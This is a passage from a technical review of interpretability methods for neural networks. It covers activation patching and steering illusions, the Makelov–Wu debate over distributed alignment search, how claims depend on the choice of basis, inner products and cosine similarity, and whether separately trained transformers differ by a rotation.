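Other directions may work through separate mechanisms. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several distinct directions that control refusal. Intervening on one could change how strongly later activations pointed along another, even when the two were perpendicular. The study therefore used a stricter test of independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other's presence in later layers unchanged, and looked for refusal directions that pass it. If several do, there is no reason to call any one of them "the" refusal direction.

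### Directions that a model doesn't normally use

A vector can also change behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this with activation patching along one direction. They replaced an activation's projection onto the direction with its value from another input, rather than adding a fixed vector.

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and then calculates

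output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third transmits the input.

If we run the network on x = 1 and patch it along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the value from x = 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, although the patch doesn't change the third entry, which normally transmits the input. The disconnected first entry differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction uses that difference to change the dormant second entry, which affects the output.

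Steering makes this even easier, because it doesn't need a disconnected entry. Adding 2 to h₂ raises the output by 4, even though the network never uses h₂ on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one name, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with the other name, "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads that detect the repeated name's position, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as desired.

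They did this once for the residual stream after layer 8 and once for the neurons of that layer's feed-forward block. The block turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs, so its neurons have a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions.

| What they patched | Loss of preference for the correct name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned neuron direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
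| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. Patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, so the block doesn't seem to transmit the signal. Yet patching one direction within the block removed almost half of the preference, and most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output was left out. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices. The success of a learned direction is therefore poor evidence that the model had learned to use it.

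The same researchers found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one neuron direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole block had almost no effect. Such patches are closely related to small weight edits, which may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't appear to store them.

### Replies to the illusion argument

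In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, object to calling these results illusions. They point out that even the intended direction in the small network, (0, 0, 1), isn't perpendicular to the null space. Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction also looks illusory by this test.

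That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the line through the remaining vector, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5 again. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because removing its null-space part leaves a vector on the same line. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the correct direction's 1.8. So the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network, with or without rescaling, and Wu and colleagues' broader objection still holds.

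Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the small network are artificial. Rotating the hidden layer's axes can put the illusory direction in the place of the third entry and make the other two new axes a disconnected and dormant pair. They argue that the same reasoning doesn't apply to the result in GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix the block's neurons with the residual stream.

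Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 too small to matter. The learned neuron direction changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 solves the task with 91.6% accuracy, so they count the result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Both points seem fair. The neuron direction does change the model's preference, but it doesn't control the answer by itself.

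The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer, so it would probably fail on other facts. In the experiment with names, they tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

If better experiments confirmed the effect, Wu and colleagues would regard it as evidence of "latent causal structure" in the network. The disagreement is partly about words. Dormant pathways matter for learning what a model could be made to do, but showing how it normally picks a name requires evidence that the pathway is active when nobody intervenes.

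### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the table for GPT-2, the learned residual direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose the model's score for an answer is h₁ + 2h₂, and switching to another input changes the activation by (1, 0). Patching the whole activation raises the score by 1. Patching only along (1, 1)/√2 changes the activation by (0.5, 0.5) and raises the score by 1.5, because it leaves out the rest of the change, (0.5, −0.5), which would have lowered the score by 0.5.

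Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole. A part can exceed the whole only if the other parts push the output back. If all inputs share the same reading direction for the answer, and θ is the angle between it and the average change in the activation, the largest possible effect of one direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. In the models they tested, the median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees for tasks with two possible answers, excluding models that cap their token scores. This gives a factor of about 3.3.

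DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction just before the output had 2.98 times the effect of the whole activation, and the one at a single word in layer 10 had 8.5 times the effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess just before the output disappeared across fourteen models.

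Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation is therefore a useful check, but it can't establish what the direction means. It wouldn't detect the illusory direction in the three-entry network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. It would also wrongly flag the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct, because that direction's effect exceeds the whole activation's. The comparison also doesn't apply directly to steering, where the researcher chooses the strength and has no second input to copy from.

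### Which interventions are more informative?

Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting each activation's projection onto it. Adding a direction shows that it can produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the normal behaviour depends on it. In the three-entry network, removing h₂ changes nothing, which shows that it is dormant, whereas removing h₃ reduces the output to 0. But removing (1, 1, 0)/√2 also reduces the output to 0, so this test can't detect every illusory direction. A model with several refusal directions might also still refuse after losing one, so a negative result is ambiguous too.

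Effects on particular later components are more specific, and Makelov and colleagues used them to support their residual direction. Three attention heads in layers 9 and 10 do most of the name copying. The researchers calculated the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also confirmed that the earlier heads that detect the repeated name write to the learned direction. This connects the direction to both the heads that produce the signal and the heads that use it. However, the method relied on other researchers' detailed analysis of the task, and no such analysis exists for most concepts.

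A researcher can make predictions on new tasks without knowing the circuit. To make them convincing, the researcher should choose the vector, layer and strength before seeing the results. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this by fixing the settings on validation data before testing on held-out data. It also examines whether the angle between the vectors for two behaviours predicts how steering one will affect the other.

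Angles between directions did help explain steering results in a speech model. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) calculated emotion directions from half of ten speakers and compared them with directions from the other half. The two "angry" directions had a cosine similarity of 0.65, but "angry" was almost as similar to "surprise", at 0.60. For "sad", the similarity between the two directions was 0.58 higher than the similarity to the closest other emotion. The size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it couldn't. The steering results were already known, so predicting the results for new emotions would be a stricter test.

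The angle between vectors isn't always a good guide to whether they steer a model, though. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors from different datasets for Qwen-3.5 9B had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 but no effect on behaviour.

New tasks help to identify a direction because each one can have a different gradient. If v₀ is perpendicular to the gradient for the first task, v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on that task. Their effects on another task will usually differ, so a correct prediction for v rules out many of the alternatives. The new tasks must be different enough, since a hundred similar requests for polite emails may all have nearly the same gradient. Swapping "France" for "China" and then checking the capital, language and continent is a better test because these tasks are more varied.

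Researchers can also start from a behaviour and look for the activations that produce it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) starts from the curves that concepts such as weekdays and months form in activation space. Moving along such a curve should change the model's answers in a natural order, and a path optimised only to produce that order should end up near the same curve. This second test bears directly on uniqueness, because the optimisation could find a different path. It may also show that a single direction is the wrong description. Straight-line distances between activations correlated with distances in behaviour at 0.89 for weekdays, but at only 0.53 for months and 0.36 for ages.

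## Which claims hold whatever basis is chosen?

Probes, lenses and steering experiments lead to claims about directions, some of which depend much more than others on the choice of axes. For example, rotating the residual stream can make the claim "entry 512 of this activation is large" false, but "adding this vector makes the model refuse" stays true as long as the vector is rotated too.

The table sorts some common claims by which changes leave them true. For a rotation or any other invertible linear map, we describe the same model in new coordinates and convert its weights, probes and steering vectors to match. For a change of dictionary, the coordinates stay the same, but we write each activation as a sum of directions from a different set.

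| Claim | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Change of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| This stored coordinate is large | No | No | Yes |
| This activation contains a large amount of this direction | Yes | Yes | No |
| These two directions are similar | Yes | No | Yes |
| This subspace carries the information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A linear probe can recover this | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding this vector alters that output | Yes | Yes | Yes |

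Small changes in a claim's wording can change whether it holds in every basis. Yao and colleagues sorted about 20 common quantities in a similar way. Whether one subspace contains another stays the same under any invertible map, but which subspace has the most variance can change, because stretching an axis increases the variance along it. A probe that works can always be converted to the new basis, but training a new one with a penalty on large weights may give a different result after stretching. The usual test of functional privilege, whether a direction has a larger effect than others of the same length, also depends on how we measure length.

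### Directions that move with the model

Directions in the residual stream can have meanings even though the stream is rotationally symmetric. Suppose a later layer uses only x₁ − x₂. Its reading direction is (1, −1), whose dot product with the activation (3, 1) is 2. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the activation becomes (2.83, −1.41) and the reading direction (0, −1.41), but their dot product is still 2.

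Changing the basis changes a direction's entries, but the direction still detects the same thing in the same texts and has the same effect on the output, so rotational symmetry alone doesn't make its meaning arbitrary.

The dot product of a reading direction with a writing direction stays the same under any invertible linear map, because the two directions transform in opposite ways. This dot product shows whether writing one concept disturbs the detector for another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy". For example, if the writing directions are (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1)/√2 for "happy", their cosine similarity is 0.71. But a cat probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the happy direction, so writing "happy" does not disturb the probe despite the overlap.

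### Similarity needs an inner product

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. If we stretch the first axis tenfold, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their dot product is now 99 and each has a squared length of 101, so the cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98.

An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Any inner product can be written as uᵀMv for some matrix M, and the ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix as M. After the stretch, we could get the old answer back by giving the first coordinate a weight of 1/100 in M. Cosine similarity therefore depends on the choice of M as well as on the two directions.

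This matters in practice because some parts of a transformer can be stretched without changing what it computes. Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so we can multiply the first entry of every key by ten and divide the first entry of every query by ten. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on a token's position. This limits which stretches are possible, but Yao and colleagues show that we can still stretch one pair relative to another.

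Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that are similar to others. Two versions of a model could compute the same function and still discard different tokens, because KeyDiff uses cosine similarity. They don't dispute that the method works well, only that the cosines explain why. As an alternative, they propose

d² = average of (q · (k₁ − k₂))²,

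where k₁ and k₂ are two keys and the average is over the queries that actually occur. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. It survives the stretching because it uses the model's own queries to decide which differences matter.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues also let the model supply the ruler, at its last layer. They call an inner product causal if it makes independently variable concepts perpendicular, and the version they use is

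uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counting equally. If we apply an invertible map to the unembedding vectors, the covariance changes too, and the changes cancel. So this kind of similarity doesn't depend on the coordinates, although it does depend on the vocabulary and on how much each word counts.

The rule matches intuitions about independent concepts, and it also converts a concept's reading direction into its writing direction by multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹. Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed conversion can work in every coordinate system, so some rule of this kind is necessary.

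The derivation requires strong assumptions. There must be as many independently variable concepts as the space has dimensions (4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B, the model tested). Also, if we pick a random word from the vocabulary, its value on one of these concepts must not help predict its value on another.

Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts, including verb forms and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but related concepts, such as the verb forms, often weren't. Golechha and coauthors argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the near-perpendicular pairs are weak evidence. They took the code from a follow-up paper by Park and coauthors, ran it on made-up categories with members like "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same pattern. The pattern also appeared with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

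Golechha and coauthors point out that multiplying by the inverse covariance pushes word vectors towards being perpendicular, and that random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.016. The researchers also found that words for joy centred on zero along the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values.

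The exceptions in Park and colleagues' results might be more informative, since random vectors wouldn't group verbs with verbs, though part of this grouping could come from shared words. If French→German and French→Spanish both subtract the same French word's vector, their cosine similarity is 0.5 even if all three word vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

The objection also applies to a later paper, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which takes values near zero under this inner product as a sign that concepts are approximately separable. Unrelated or meaningless concepts could give the same values.

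Park and colleagues' steering results are better evidence, because they don't rely on angles. Adding the converted male→female direction to LLaMA-2's activations made "queen" more likely than "king" without making "King" more likely than "king". With the prompt "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word. These results support the conversion at the last layer, but Park and colleagues didn't test it at intermediate layers, where most steering takes place.

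### Can training fix the cosines?

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that cosine similarities can depend on a detail of training that doesn't affect a model's predictions. They studied simple recommendation models, which give each user and each item (a film, for example) a vector and use their dot product to predict whether the user will choose the item.

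If we double one entry of every user vector and halve the same entry of every item vector, the predictions stay the same but the cosines change. Whether training rules out this rescaling depends on the penalty it uses to keep numbers small. Suppose a user and an item each have one number, and the product must be 4. A penalty on the product is the same for 1 × 4 and 2 × 2, but a penalty on the sum of the squares is lower for 2 × 2, because 4 + 4 = 8 and 1 + 16 = 17.

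Steck and colleagues proved that the same holds for whole models. The cosines are unique when users and items have separate penalties, but arbitrary when the penalty is on the product. In one case with the product penalty, a permitted rescaling makes all items perpendicular to one another. They also trained both versions on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. With the product penalty, the similarities between items differed greatly across three reasonable rescalings.

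Unique cosines aren't necessarily meaningful, though. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the penalty that makes the cosines unique also gives the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs and experiments cover only linear models.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling is generally no longer allowed, because it would change some of the lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, because the earlier rescaling has already changed the angles.

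This is mostly right, but the proof doesn't cover some special cases. If the only item vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), rescaling each coordinate separately can turn them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.5. With many items in varied directions, a rescaling that keeps every length at 1 but changes the similarities is very unlikely to exist.

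Bouhsine's remedy suits models that learn to compare whole sentences or images, since many of these use length-1 vectors in training. It doesn't apply to most directions in a language model, because ordinary training on next-word prediction doesn't constrain the residual stream in this way. Even among text-comparison models, cosine similarity is more reliable for some than for others, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for this.

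### Comparisons that ignore rotation

Researchers who compare two networks usually don't want the result to depend on how each network stores its activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing relations between inputs. In its linear form, it works as follows:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and subtract each network's mean activation.
2. For each network, make a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs.
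3. Treat each table as one long vector and calculate the cosine similarity between the two.

A rotation doesn't change any of the dot products, so it doesn't change CKA. CKA is 1 if the two networks' activations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

Procrustes fitting finds the rotation Q that makes XQ as close as possible to Y, where X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is USVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. The remaining distance between XQ and Y measures how much the networks differ apart from the rotation.

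A comparison can also ignore too many differences. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same result after any invertible linear map of the activations. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and coauthors that such a measure can't distinguish two networks if their activation vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs and the activations are linearly independent. With 500 texts and 768 entries, for example, an invertible linear map can turn almost any set of activations into almost any other.

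Two networks can also have a high CKA score despite large differences. Suppose they share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has 100 directions of its own with a variance of 1. With many inputs, their CKA is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99, although they share only one of their 101 directions. *Representation Biases* raises the concern that real networks may look alike mainly because the easiest features dominate their activations, whether or not those features matter most to the computation. A more optimistic explanation is that there are only a few good ways to represent the data, so networks tend to find similar ones.

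### Do separately trained networks share axes?

CKA and Procrustes fitting also don't measure what individual neurons do. Suppose one network has a neuron for cats and a neuron for cars, while another has two neurons that each respond to a mix of cats and cars. If the second network's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for comparisons of brains as well as artificial networks. They ask whether the tuning of individual neurons is arbitrary, as comparisons that ignore rotation implicitly assume, or whether some axes are privileged.

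To test whether two networks share axes or only a space, one can match individual neurons across them, then rotate one network's activations at random and match them again. The match should get worse if the networks share axes as well as a space, and should change little if they share only a space. This tests for axes that recur between networks, so it goes further than finding that one network's neurons are easier to interpret than random directions.

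*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* examines why privileged axes arise. Artificial networks develop neurons for particular categories without being given information about which categories matter to people, so the importance of faces or food to people may not fully explain selective responses to them. The paper proposes that functions like ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, make some axes more useful than others. To test this, the researchers trained image classifiers while pushing the classifiers' axes towards or away from those of a reference network.

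If this explanation is right, it gives no reason to expect shared axes in a transformer's residual stream, where no such function acts on individual coordinates. Two training runs could produce similar neurons whose outputs point in unrelated directions.

### A random rotation between training runs

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether the residual streams of separately trained transformers differ mainly by a rotation. The study used transformers with 104,000 parameters that process sequences of brackets, and nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512-dimensional activation vectors.

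McCann trained an SAE on one run's activations and applied it to another run's. McCann then used Procrustes fitting on a batch of activations to find the best rotation between the two runs, rotated the second run's activations, and applied the same SAE again.

| Measure | Model | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the other run's SAE | Bracket model | Below 0 | 0.97–0.99 |
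| Variance explained by the other run's SAE | Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Correlation of each latent's activity across runs | Bracket model | 0.03–0.51 | 0.27–0.74 |
| Correlation of each latent's activity across runs | Pythia-70m | 0.01–0.08 | 0.25–0.44 |

The ranges cover different places in the network. A negative explained variance means the SAE does worse than predicting the average activation.

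But good reconstruction doesn't show that the two runs have the same features. In the bracket models, the SAE also explained 94–98% of the variance of random Gaussian noise with matching mean and covariance, so a rotation that only lined up the high-variance directions could produce most of the improvement.

The correlations are more informative, because they compare when each latent is active on the same texts. In Pythia-70m, a single rotation raised the share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer. Many latents therefore correspond after the rotation, but far from all of them. Nelson and colleagues also found a partial match after rotating one run of Pythia-160M onto another.

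McCann also found that the fitted rotations look random. The distance between a random rotation matrix in d dimensions and the identity matrix is about √(2d), which is 32.00 for Pythia-70m. The average distance for the fitted rotations was 31.99. Their eigenvalues were also distributed as expected for random rotations.

A rotation that moved every coordinate one place along would also pass the distance test and have evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann ruled out a simple reordering by checking that the best-fitting reordering was only slightly closer to R than the identity was. Although R's randomness is good evidence that the runs don't share coordinates, it isn't evidence that they share features, because fitting a rotation between two unrelated sets of activations could also give a random-looking R.

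Before any rotation, at least 98% of the latents in one run's SAE at intermediate layers had a writing direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to one in another run's SAE. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, because with about 4,000 latents in 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. McCann explains the result by saying that the writing directions agree while the reading directions don't, but a rotation of the activations should rotate both.

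A possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random directions and many latents barely moved during training. The agreement would then come from the SAEs, not from the language models.

### Do steering vectors transfer too?

McCann writes in the abstract that the rotation also transfers steering vectors between models, but the reported experiments only used vectors that hadn't been rotated. In Pythia-70m, McCann took vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one run and added them to the other runs. There, the vectors changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run.

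McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure captures only how much the output changed, not whether the sentiment reversed. A vector in the wrong coordinates might change the output just by disrupting the model. In the bracket models, where some runs shared fixed input and output weights, a vector for bracket depth transferred well without rotation. This makes sense because the shared output weights fix the direction that represents depth.

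So a rotated steering vector could plausibly work in another model, but the study didn't show it. The models also aren't exact rotated copies of each other. Even after McCann aligned the weights of the bracket models as well as possible, the effects of removing parts of one model only moderately predicted the effects in another, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. Both language models in these comparisons are tiny by current standards, and McCann leaves tests on models with more than 10 billion parameters to future work.

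Directions can also move during a single training run. In one Pythia-70m run, the rotation fitted between steps 3,000 and 143,000 was a distance of 16.81 from the identity, so the average cosine similarity between a coordinate axis and its rotated version was about 0.72, compared with about 0 between separate runs. An SAE from the earlier step failed on the later activations but explained 73% of their variance after the rotation. A researcher who names a direction early in training may have to find it again later.

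### What separately trained models could share

If two models differ by a random rotation, there is no reason to give coordinate 512 the same label in both. But a rotation preserves angles, so the relations among directions could still be the same. If the direction for "joy" is closer to "excitement" than to "calm" in one model, the same should be true in the other, and the cosines between corresponding directions should be equal.

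If the models instead differ by a more general linear map, the cosines can change, but other relations still hold. For example, if the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman" in one model, the two steps are also equal in the other. The dot products between reading and writing directions, which show which concepts interfere with each other, also stay the same.

Researchers could test how much two models share by fitting a map between their activations on general text, then using it to convert a direction for a concept that wasn't in that text. If the converted direction detects the concept in the other model and steers that model in the same way, the two directions have the same role. Comparing the best rotation with the best invertible map would show whether the models also share the angles between directions. A rotation that matches only the high-variance directions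 would be a useful control, since McCann's results suggest that it might reconstruct activations well without matching any concepts.
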